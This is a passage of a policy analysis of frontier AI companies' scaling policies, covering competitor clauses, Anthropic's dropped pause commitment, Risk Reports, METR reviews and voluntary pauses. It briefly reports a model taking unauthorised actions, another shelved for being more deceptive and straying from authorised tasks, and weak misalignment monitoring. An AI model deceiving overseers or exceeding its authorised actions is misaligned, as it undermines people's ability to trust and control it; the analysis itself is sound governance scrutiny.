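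OpenAI's clause is the most careful of the three. In its announcement, OpenAI set four conditions for adjusting its safeguards: it must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. It may adjust them only in the area where the rival's model is dangerous.

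Under the framework, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether safeguards are good enough. This includes rivals' models and what is publicly known about their protections. OpenAI attaches none of the four conditions to this step. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because other deployments had raised the baseline risk, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered a requirement.

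Google DeepMind similarly considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. Before releasing a model that could help with an attack, it may consider whether another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. It also says its recommended security levels are "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them. For a model that could automate the work of its own AI researchers, it recommends a very high security level but stresses that the entire field must adopt it. The company doesn't say what it would do then if the field refused.

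Version 1.1 of Meta's policy included a comparison with rivals in the threshold itself, which depends on how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical threshold and the company couldn't reduce the risk. Read literally, though, a model doesn't uniquely enable an attack if a rival's model would help just as much. If two companies with this rule released equally dangerous models, neither would have crossed its threshold, because each could point to the other's model. The second version, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, still starts from catastrophic outcomes and scenarios that could lead to them.

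### Three firms and one weak safeguard

Suppose that firms A, B and C sell equally capable models, and attackers try 100 times to get each model to help with a weapon. A blocks 95 attempts, B blocks 90 and C blocks 80. This invented example shows how clauses that each look reasonable can lower everyone's safeguards.

| Stage | Blocked by A, B and C (out of 100) | Successes if attackers stay put | Successes if all 300 attempts go to the weakest model |
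|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 95, 90, 80 | 35 | 60 |
| A and B match C | 80, 80, 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Each in turn goes five points below the weakest rival | 75, 70, 65 | 90 | 105 |
| They do it again | 60, 55, 50 | 135 | 150 |

At the second stage, A and B use a clause that lets them match a less protective rival. If every attacker already uses the weakest model, this adds no harm, because 60 attempts succeed either way. If attackers keep using their current models, successful attempts rise from 35 to 60. The argument from marginal risk therefore depends on attackers finding the weakest model and switching to it. A well-organised group probably would, but an amateur might use the chatbot they already have.

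Matching also does damage later, when the rival improves. Suppose C strengthens its safeguards and now blocks 95 attempts. If A and B had kept their old safeguards, the weakest model would block 90, and at most 30 of the 300 attempts would succeed. But A and B now block only 80, so attackers can switch from C to either of them and succeed 60 times, as before. C's spending on safety has not reduced that number, and C now has a reason to use a competitor clause of its own. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind promises to restore its old safeguards once the rival improves.

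Matching lowers safeguards only to C's level. The last two rows show how they can fall further without a floor, when each firm may lower its safeguards as long as the added risk is small. No firm goes more than five points below its weakest rival, and each can truthfully call its step small. Vaughan described the same drift at NASA, though here it is spread across three organisations.

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would prevent this further decline if all three firms made it. The firm with the weakest safeguards could never use the clause, so the lowest level couldn't fall. But A could still go from 95 to 81. Only the condition about overall risk might stop that, depending on the same uncertain guess about where attackers go, and OpenAI makes that guess itself.

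The floor also depends on accurate measurement. If A underestimates C's safeguards by five points, it might lower its own to 76, believing C is at 75. A would then be the weakest of the three, and B could make the same mistake about A and drop to 72. OpenAI's promises to confirm the facts rigorously and share its evidence matter because they give others a chance to catch the error. A stronger clause would also measure added risk from the level before any company loosened its safeguards, and would expire when the rival caught up.

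### What Anthropic stopped promising

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, goes well beyond a competitor clause by removing the unilateral pause commitment. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised to stop training or deployment if safeguards fell behind capabilities, whatever rivals did, except as the footnote allowed.

In its place, Anthropic published a table with two sets of measures for each capability threshold. One set lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the other lists what it thinks all developers would have to do to keep the risk low. Anthropic says it will argue for the measures in the second set and try to set an example, but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

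The sets are nearly the same at two of the four thresholds. To guard against help with known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 ones, and it expects these to meet the industry standard too. It also expects to be able to show that its models won't carry out serious sabotage.

The industry standard and Anthropic's own plan differ at the two higher thresholds. For novel biological and chemical weapons, the industry standard would probably require security at about the fourth of RAND's five levels, strong enough to resist very capable attackers. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections like its current ones to more uses of its models, study the most worrying routes to such a weapon, and advise policymakers.

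The recommended standard is stricter still for models that could dramatically speed up AI research. A developer should be able to argue that even its chief executive couldn't use the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. It tracks such projects in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it calls targets, not hard commitments. It says it will try not to lower goals merely because it has missed them.

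### Promises that start when rivals act alike

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.

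In the second case, there is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument about its own model. Anthropic will then match or exceed their safeguards, again delaying if necessary. In the third case, one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay anything.

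The appendix promises no pause in the case that worries people most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The first promise doesn't apply in a close race, and the second depends on all the relevant competitors, so it doesn't apply if even one is reckless.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. Anthropic admits that it often won't know enough about its rivals to tell whether one of these situations applies, and says it will use its best judgement. Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, thinks the appendix's benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small. He wanted to avoid a burdensome promise that depends on facts about rivals the company can't observe.

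As GovAI describes the change, Anthropic's old policy started with demanding safeguards and let the company lower them if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Under the new policy, Anthropic starts with less demanding safeguards and adopts stronger ones if rivals do or if it has a clear lead. Safeguards therefore no longer stay high by default when nobody can tell what rivals are doing.

Anthropic added a check on arguments about marginal risk. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic must also describe what it knows about competitors, how this affected its judgement, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Google DeepMind requires much less of itself in a similar case, but Anthropic's check still doesn't require any outsider to agree.

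### The collective action argument

Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem, in which everyone might be better off if all acted but no one can get that result alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

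The case for pausing depends on how much risk rivals would add in response. Suppose, using invented numbers, that all developers together create a 10% chance of catastrophe, and Anthropic's models account for two percentage points of it. If Anthropic pauses, the total falls to 9% if its rivals' response adds one point, but rises to 11% if it adds three. Anthropic gives no estimate of this added risk. It says only that the situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

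That would be enough reason to reject an unconditional promise, which has to be right in every case. But the footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival moved ahead without equivalent ones. To justify reversing the default as well, Anthropic needs to show that pausing while rivals continue would usually do harm, and that it can't expect to recognise the exceptions early enough to make promises about them. Karnofsky argues for both points, but mostly from his reading of the political climate and of competitors he declines to name.

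The argument is also much stronger against a pause of years than against one of weeks. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its own scaling without waiting for its rivals, and it remained competitive. Besides the two-week pause in some of its training, it delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) while it gathered more evidence about the models' behaviour. Anthropic could have replaced its open-ended promise with a limited one, such as a delay of up to two months while it built a missing safeguard.

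A company that blames a collective action problem should also be trying to solve it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes combining collective action among developers with government measures to help safety keep up with capabilities. Such cooperation carries legal risk. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' public support for slowing down was an illegal agreement between competitors.

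### Anthropic's review of its own strategy

Anthropic published an unusually full account of what it had hoped its first policy would do. It says the policy was meant to push its own staff to build safeguards in time, encourage rivals to adopt similar policies, and give Anthropic an occasion at each threshold to persuade others that the danger was real. Anthropic also hoped that governments would be ready to help by the time the hardest safeguards came due.

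Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely been fulfilled. It had built better filters for dangerous requests to meet the ASL-3 standard, at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union had started to require such documents. The other hopes had mostly not been fulfilled, and Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy.

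One was what Anthropic called a "zone of ambiguity" in test results. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The company had added safeguards as a precaution, but found it hard to persuade other people to act on evidence that left its own staff unsure.

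Another reason was political. Anthropic wrote that governments now put competitiveness and growth first, and that discussion of safety had made little progress at the US federal level.

The last was that no company could achieve some of the later safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND's finding that SL5, RAND's highest security level, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. SL5 is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would betray the spirit of the policy.

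These reasons are specific, and the first draws on experience, so Anthropic does better on the test of evidence here than it did with several of its 2024 changes. But the reasons match the deleted promise less well. RAND's finding is about SL5, while the security that version 3.0 recommends for the industry at its two highest thresholds is roughly SL4. A company working at speed may be unable to reach SL4 either, but Anthropic's example doesn't show that.

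The three reasons also don't count against pausing by themselves. A cautious developer can wait for better tests if today's are ambiguous, or for a safeguard that isn't possible yet. Waiting becomes a bad idea only if rivals don't wait and the world is worse off as a result, so each of the three reasons depends on the collective action argument. By the test of independence, the change depends almost entirely on rivals. To its credit, Anthropic says so openly, but it offers little evidence of what rivals would do.

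### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the original idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the new version of its policy the following month. His personal defence of the revision is longer and blunter than the company's. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that its promise was binding. He says the revision was mainly a correction of design faults, and wasn't a response to a sudden rise in risk or to fresh news about regulation.

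Karnofsky thought the old policy's most serious fault was its effect on the company's own judgement. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the highest thresholds within two years. Crossing one would probably have meant a long pause, because Karnofsky saw no realistic way to build the required protections in time. Everyone involved therefore had a strong reason to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of this, but he felt the pressure and expected it to grow.

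This is the best argument for version 3.0, because it would apply even if Anthropic cared only about safety. A rule that punishes people severely for an honest finding will tend to produce fewer honest findings. But Anthropic could fix this problem without removing the pause, by letting someone else decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. Responding to a similar suggestion, to require outside reviews sooner, Karnofsky says that few suitable organisations exist and that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage.

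Karnofsky also argues from experience that a company works harder towards a goal it might achieve. The demand for robust protection against jailbreaks was hard to meet but achievable, and it got busy people in many departments to work on the same problem. The demands of ASL-4 were so far out of reach that staff could only gamble on projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope for more time.

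He thinks pausing as a warning to the world would probably backfire while the evidence remained unclear. Anthropic would look alarmist, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause, and has a private document describing when one might be right. But he doubts that anyone can write those conditions down well enough to bind a company to them.

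### Whether this was double-loop learning

Version 3.0 changed the policy's objective, as double-loop learning requires. The old objective was to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptably low. The new policy puts much more weight on the total risk from all developers' models, so a dangerous release by Anthropic could count as acceptable if it added little to that total or brought enough benefit.

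Anthropic also said it had given up its assumptions that it would be clear when models reached thresholds and that governments would respond. It is less clear whether people's beliefs changed too, as May's stricter standard requires. Karnofsky says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal of the policies, so for him version 3.0 mostly brought the text into line with what he already believed. Other employees had described the earlier policy as a firm promise to pause, and for them the new version may reflect a real change of mind.

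Anthropic could also have named signs that a pause would help after all, such as two leading rivals publicly promising to match it. The appendix does a little of this by describing when the company would delay. But that promise requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so Anthropic could easily keep believing its argument without facing a clear test of it.

### Objections and the replies to them

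Few critics say that Anthropic should have kept the old promise at any cost. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks it was better for the company to admit in advance that it wouldn't keep its word than to break it quietly on the day of a launch. But he objects that people had relied on the promise. In an earlier online argument, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who doubted it hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

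Anthropic's defenders reply that every version allowed for amendment and that anyone could read the escape clause. This is a fair answer to the charge that the company broke its own rules, but a poor one to people who took a job, dropped a criticism or supported voluntary policies over legislation because of what they had heard. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, concedes that much of the original text, and many employees' statements about it, made the promise sound far more ironclad than it was, and that this showed poor judgement.

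A related objection is that competition was the real motive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made no sense to make "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics took this to mean that safety had become too expensive. Kaplan denied that the change was a U-turn and argued that stopping would help nobody. His remark fits both readings, since a company would say much the same thing whether it feared losing the race or feared that a less careful rival would win.

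Kaplan added that if all of Anthropic's competitors were transparently doing the right thing, Anthropic would do as well or better. thezvi answers that this makes the least responsible major rival the standard. The appendix differs slightly from that description. It requires Anthropic to match its rivals' safeguards if all of them are careful, but if one is careless, the promise to match doesn't apply and only the company's own plans remain. In that case thezvi's objection is too mild, because Anthropic isn't bound to match even the careless rival.

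The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic should have seen this coming. The journalist Garrison Lovely called it "extremely foreseeable" that the company couldn't keep its promises. Sam Bowman of Anthropic replied that the company had misjudged how the political environment would develop. That may be true of governments, but competition was predictable. METR's 2023 proposal already discussed what should happen if careful developers slowed down and careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a company in that position might continue, provided it had exhausted the alternatives and told its employees, its board and the government that its scaling was no longer safe.

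Anthropic's founders and advisers therefore knew about the problem when they made the promise. They seem to have learned since then that it is harder to escape than they had hoped, because test results are less clear and governments less interested. This is a real lesson, and it supports a weaker promise, but it doesn't excuse how confidently some employees described the old one. The timing is also awkward. According to Thomas, staff were discussing something like version 3.0 as early as January 2025, more than a year before the public heard of it. In that time Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2, both still built on the old promise.

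Others worry about the effects of the change. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the emphasis on public reporting, but said that without clear tripwires, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Karnofsky would answer that the tripwires were never as clear as they looked. thezvi doubts that fear of embarrassment over a missed goal can push a company as hard as the threat of having to stop. Karnofsky accepts that this is an open question, but thinks the old policy also worked mainly through embarrassment and internal pressure.

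Another danger is that other companies may copy the weaker promise. Karnofsky replies that little would be lost, because no leading developer would have paused for long even under a policy that required it. If he is right, every scaling policy that still contains a promise to pause is less credible.

### A mixed verdict from GovAI

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who reviewed version 3.0 for GovAI, began with a negative view and became more favourable as they studied it. They think dropping the pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already thought a pause unlikely, and they point out that the company kept all its existing protections.

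They compare three choices. Anthropic could have kept the promise, paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the promise and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its added risk was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third choice because they think an honest weaker policy is better than a strong one the company won't follow.

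The comparison leaves out intermediate options, although Williams and Freund suggest some themselves. Anthropic could have promised a minimum staff or budget for its safety goals, or required its board to approve any model above a certain level of capability. Neither would depend on what rivals do. They also think a company that blames a lack of regulation should campaign harder for it, and that Anthropic has so far done less than its own argument calls for. In their view, whether the revision does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and on whether other companies copy the new reporting or only the weaker promise.

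## What the companies did after rewriting

By December 2026, Anthropic had been working under version 3 for nine months, long enough for a first check of how it was carrying out the policy.

The conduct test is whether a company did what it promised in its new policy, and whether it ever accepted a burden that the new policy no longer required. Keeping an easy promise proves little about why a company gave up a harder one. Accepting an optional burden is better evidence of its motive, because a company that only wanted relief from its old rule would have declined the burden.

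### Risk Reports and their reviewers

GovAI notes that in version 3 Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It published the first in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, so it has kept to the schedule. In between, it issued a separate report on a model called Mythos Preview, in which it judged the overall risk very low but higher than for earlier models, and expected to need faster progress on safety to keep it low.

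In its 186-page August report, Anthropic revealed that it had built a model more capable than its Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats a different admission as the most serious. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic hadn't run its biological weapons filters on its contractors' chats.

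That gap lasted into the first weeks of version 3, in which Anthropic promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections, including those filters. The policy allows exemptions for trusted users, so whether Anthropic broke the promise depends partly on how well it had vetted the contractors. Either way, Anthropic disclosed the episode, which suggests it was not interested only in appearances.

Outside review has been less regular. Version 3.2 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review of any Risk Report, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report. METR has reviewed parts of both reports. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, METR's staff read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions.

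On 20 October, METR published a more critical review of the August report's section on misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

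Anthropic delivered its August report on time. METR, the outside reviewer, accepted the report's main conclusion but rejected much of the argument for it. The reason METR did accept will weaken as the models improve. The report described the situation on 15 July, and METR gave its verdict 97 days after that date, when Anthropic was preparing newer models.

### Goals met, moved and retired

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains many of the plans that replaced the company's firmer promises. Anthropic keeps a public log of changes to the roadmap, so the record up to 19 October is fairly easy to follow.

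| Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report on how changes to data retention could improve safeguards | Spring 2026 | Finished on 29 March; Anthropic then decided against a follow-up goal |
| First phase of ambitious security research | 15 May, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Proposals for policymakers | 1 July | Logged as fulfilled on 8 July |
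| Measures to keep training in line with Claude's Constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its models should behave | 1 October | Partly done, then retired |
| Automated attacks on its own safeguards that outdo its bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Completed early |
| Automated investigation of attacks by users | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Central records of all critical AI development work | 1 January 2027 | Open |
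| Broad improvements to security | 1 July 2027 | Open, with two areas added |

Anthropic's clearest success is the goal it completed early. Its bug bounty pays outsiders who find ways round its safeguards, and the company wanted an internal method that would outperform all of them combined. It built an automated system and tested it on 8 bounty questions against each of three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

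The contests don't quite measure the goal, because they compare the system with only the single best submission. Ten people who each find a different weakness might be more useful than one person who finds the worst one. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were also more substantial taken together, but this is its own assessment, and it has promised to publish more detail.

The security research goal slipped by four and a half months. Anthropic said it had moved staff to more urgent security work, which is a reasonable trade if true. The log also contains one of the better examples of learning in the record, in which Anthropic tested a belief it had written down and then made its plans more demanding. In May, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two, but decided to finish the first phase anyway so it could judge better. By October, it had built prototypes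 and was planning to run some models in isolated environments soon.

The Constitution goal is harder to judge. Anthropic had promised in the earlier Roadmap to check its training data systematically. It ran the check on a sample, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely. That result is specific evidence about the measure it dropped, although the check may have found nothing because it was a poor one. Anthropic also admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment on deliberately misaligned models less extensively than it intended. It then retired the whole goal, 18 days after the deadline, while it considered which goals would work better. It could instead have kept the unfinished part and set a new deadline.

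Anthropic had already relaxed another part of the same goal in July, though it described the change as a clarification. It had planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal change, but now counts the 90 days from the deployment of a model trained on the new text. If staff changed the text on 1 January and deployed such a model on 1 May, the deadline for publishing the new version would move from the beginning of April to the end of July.

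### A threshold announced in a prospectus

The Roadmap also describes what Anthropic expected to have finished by the time its models could dramatically speed up research. Anthropic thought this was plausible as soon as early 2027, but it declared before then, in a document for investors, that the threshold had been met.

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale on 26 October and amended it twice. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the versions. In the first, Anthropic warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened at least once, and that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. It also removed a statement that none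 of its current models exceeded the threshold. Its shares began trading nine days later.

The day before that last amendment, Anthropic judged in its safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. This judgment is compatible with the finding because the finding was about future models, and version 3.4 allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling in the rate of progress as well as an observed one.

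METR had already found that Anthropic was close to the threshold. Anthropic's public August report accurately put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but few readers would have guessed how close to two it was. METR's staff read the unredacted version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. They thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

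The timing test also applies here, because version 3.4 made this threshold harder to cross and took effect on 8 July, one week before the date the August report describes. Whether the new wording changed the July answer depends on which past rate Anthropic used to calculate the acceleration. But if Anthropic wanted the new wording to delay an awkward finding, it delayed it by only four months. Anthropic could have waited for a released model to cross the threshold, but it made the more cautious choice and acted on a forecast.

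Anthropic may have given up little by making the declaration, though. A company selling shares has a legal reason to disclose material facts about its business, and investors may like that research is speeding up. Anthropic also withheld some of its forecasts, saying they could help competitors, so outsiders have its conclusion but not all the evidence for it.

### What Anthropic paused

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), describing several voluntary measures. Press reports differed about what the company had paused. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) also mentioned a release, but described a delay in training.

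*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a more exact passage from the essay. According to that passage, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists pausing model launches as a separate measure, so the six weeks apply to pretraining. Amodei attached no such dates to the pause in launches.

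Existing models stayed on sale, and smaller experiments continued. Anthropic can extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei also announced an experimental rule that is closer to an if-then commitment. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

The policy didn't require the delay. Anthropic's planned measures at the AI research threshold don't include a pause. The appendix would require one if Anthropic had a clear lead, but Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He presented the delay as a voluntary choice to meet a higher standard, which Anthropic had made clear in version 3.1 that it was free to do.

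Even so, the delay gives Anthropic time to finish part of its own plan, the central records of its development work. On 19 October these were still incomplete, with a target of 1 January. Anthropic declared the threshold met 52 days before that target. Without the delay, it could have begun training its next model, presumably one of those the forecast was about, before completing a safeguard that it had itself tied to the threshold. Amodei gave other reasons for waiting, so the timing may be a coincidence.

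### What the delay cost

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The conduct test depends on whether he is right, because a pause is evidence only if it sets the company back.

In the AI Futures Project's model, the pretraining delay sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland, a forecaster at the project, thinks this is slightly too low. The estimate is small because the rest of the company's research continues. Anthropic also expects that research to recover some of the lost time, but "far from all" of it, according to a footnote in the essay quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

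Both men could be right, because a company might launch its next product weeks late and lose customers to a rival even though the world reaches dangerous capabilities almost as soon as it would have otherwise. The commercial loss matters for judging Anthropic's motives, and the delay of two or three days matters for safety. Lifland thinks the 14-day wait would do more. He estimates that if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming acceleration, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

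Investors didn't seem to regard the delay as a sacrifice. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company's shares closed 15.9% higher that day. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks and was the subject of rumours about a codebreaking breakthrough. But the rise makes it harder to argue that Anthropic's owners would have punished it for pausing.

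A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover. Anthropic's computing schedule from before the decision would be a better check. If the company had reserved computers for a large pretraining run in November and then cancelled the run, the delay was real. Evaluators with employee-like access, whom Anthropic has begun to admit, could check that schedule and report the answer without revealing anything about the model.

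Moving staff is harder to explain as routine. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. They will still be off those teams after January.

This was also Anthropic's second pause of the year. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. That pause followed two incidents that had become public in late July, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. A company has to be seen to react when such incidents become public. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the November delay, so it is better evidence than the summer pause.

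### The model OpenAI shelved

In a comparable case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters on 28 September. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

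That explanation doesn't point to the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, because a model can lie more often without becoming more capable in the areas they cover. The framework may still have played a part. OpenAI had placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity a month earlier, so a close successor would probably have needed strong safeguards too, including protection against a misaligned model. But Jain cited company standards in general, and the simplest interpretation is that OpenAI held the model back under a standard outside its scaling policy or a broad judgement about safeguards.

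In April 2025 OpenAI reduced what its policy said about models acting on their own, and critics suspected that it wanted fewer obstacles to a release. Seventeen months later it gave up a planned release because of how a model behaved, which counts in its favour. The setback was probably moderate, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

It also shows how little outsiders can check when a company doesn't publish its standard. If the score that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to reach were in a published policy, anyone could ask whether GPT-6.2 Astra had reached it. Instead, outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that the later model was good enough, and they wouldn't know if the company lowered the standard for the next one.

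### The critics' view of Anthropic

Many of Anthropic's critics are not satisfied with its conduct. On 18 November, twelve days before Amodei's essay, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

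The statement is mainly a judgement about strategy, and a six-week delay doesn't address it. Amodei's reply is what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts good practices and others copy them to compete for staff and customers. He acknowledges a tension, because a company that stays ahead to set an example also speeds up the field. Someone who thinks the harm from that speed outweighs the benefit of the example will reject the strategy even if Anthropic keeps every promise in its policy. The number of signatures is therefore better evidence of how much people trust the company than of whether version 3.0 was an honest correction.

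In October, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, publicly criticised Anthropic, and Amodei answered him. Amodei maintains in his November essay that the company has often given up revenue, or large parts of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), who had covered the exchange, takes a middle view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own near-term disadvantage and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances compel it to act in ways that aren't obvious.

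Those forced cases matter because outsiders can see them as either virtue or weakness. In November Anthropic faced protests outside its offices, public resignations and growing support in Washington for restrictions on AI. A delay might have been good politics as well as good safety practice, which would be what May calls political learning.

### Restraint without a promise

Anthropic paused twice within a year of dropping its promise to pause. If it had dropped the promise only because pausing is expensive, it should have been reluctant to pause once nothing required it. The pauses therefore rule out the simplest version of the view that Anthropic was loosening its commitments, and support the view that it rewrote its policy because of what it had learned.

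In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, suppose the odds are 5 to 6, slightly against learning. If a voluntary pause that required a large sacrifice is three times as likely under the learning reading, the odds become 5 to 2 in favour, or about 71%. If the pause required little sacrifice, or earned a lot of goodwill, it might be only one and a half times as likely, and the odds become 5 to 4, or about 56%. Most of the disagreement about the November delay is about which ratio is more accurate.

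The same restraint weakens Anthropic's collective action argument for version 3.0, at least as a case against short pauses, because Amodei has now judged that the company can withstand a pause of at least six weeks.

A voluntary pause doesn't replace a promise to pause, because the company chooses when it starts, how long it lasts and what would end it. Anthropic chose to pause shortly after it had released Mythos 5.2 and sold $81 billion of shares. A promise might have required the same delay a year earlier, when the company had less money and a rival was about to launch. Competitors deciding whether to slow down too, and legislators deciding whether a law is necessary, could also have planned around a promise, which they can't do with Amodei's present opinion.

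He seems to recognise this, since he hopes to formalise the company's voluntary steps over time and wants a law that could block training when safeguards fall behind. Unless one of those things happens first, Anthropic will use an unpublished standard to decide in January whether its security and alignment have improved enough to start training.

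## How much of each revision the companies disclose

Few people compare two versions of a scaling policy clause by clause. Most rely on the revision account, which is the company's own changelog, marked-up text or announcement. The disclosure test is whether the company identifies loosened clauses in that account as clearly as tightened ones. Two studies have compared the texts closely enough to check.

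### Clauses that lost detail

xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their policies while Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI were scoring them against 65 criteria, so the team could compare old and new versions. At least two reviewers checked each score for consistency.

In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In August, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. It also changed its commitment to notify law enforcement immediately to a statement that it may do so.

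Google DeepMind made similar edits that September. Version 2.0 of its policy listed what the company would use to monitor a released model, including misuse incidents and continued testing, while Version 3.0 refers only to post-market monitoring. The company had promised to update its safety cases as it learned more, but now says it may update them if it thinks this is necessary. It also replaced the names of three oversight councils with "appropriate governance function".

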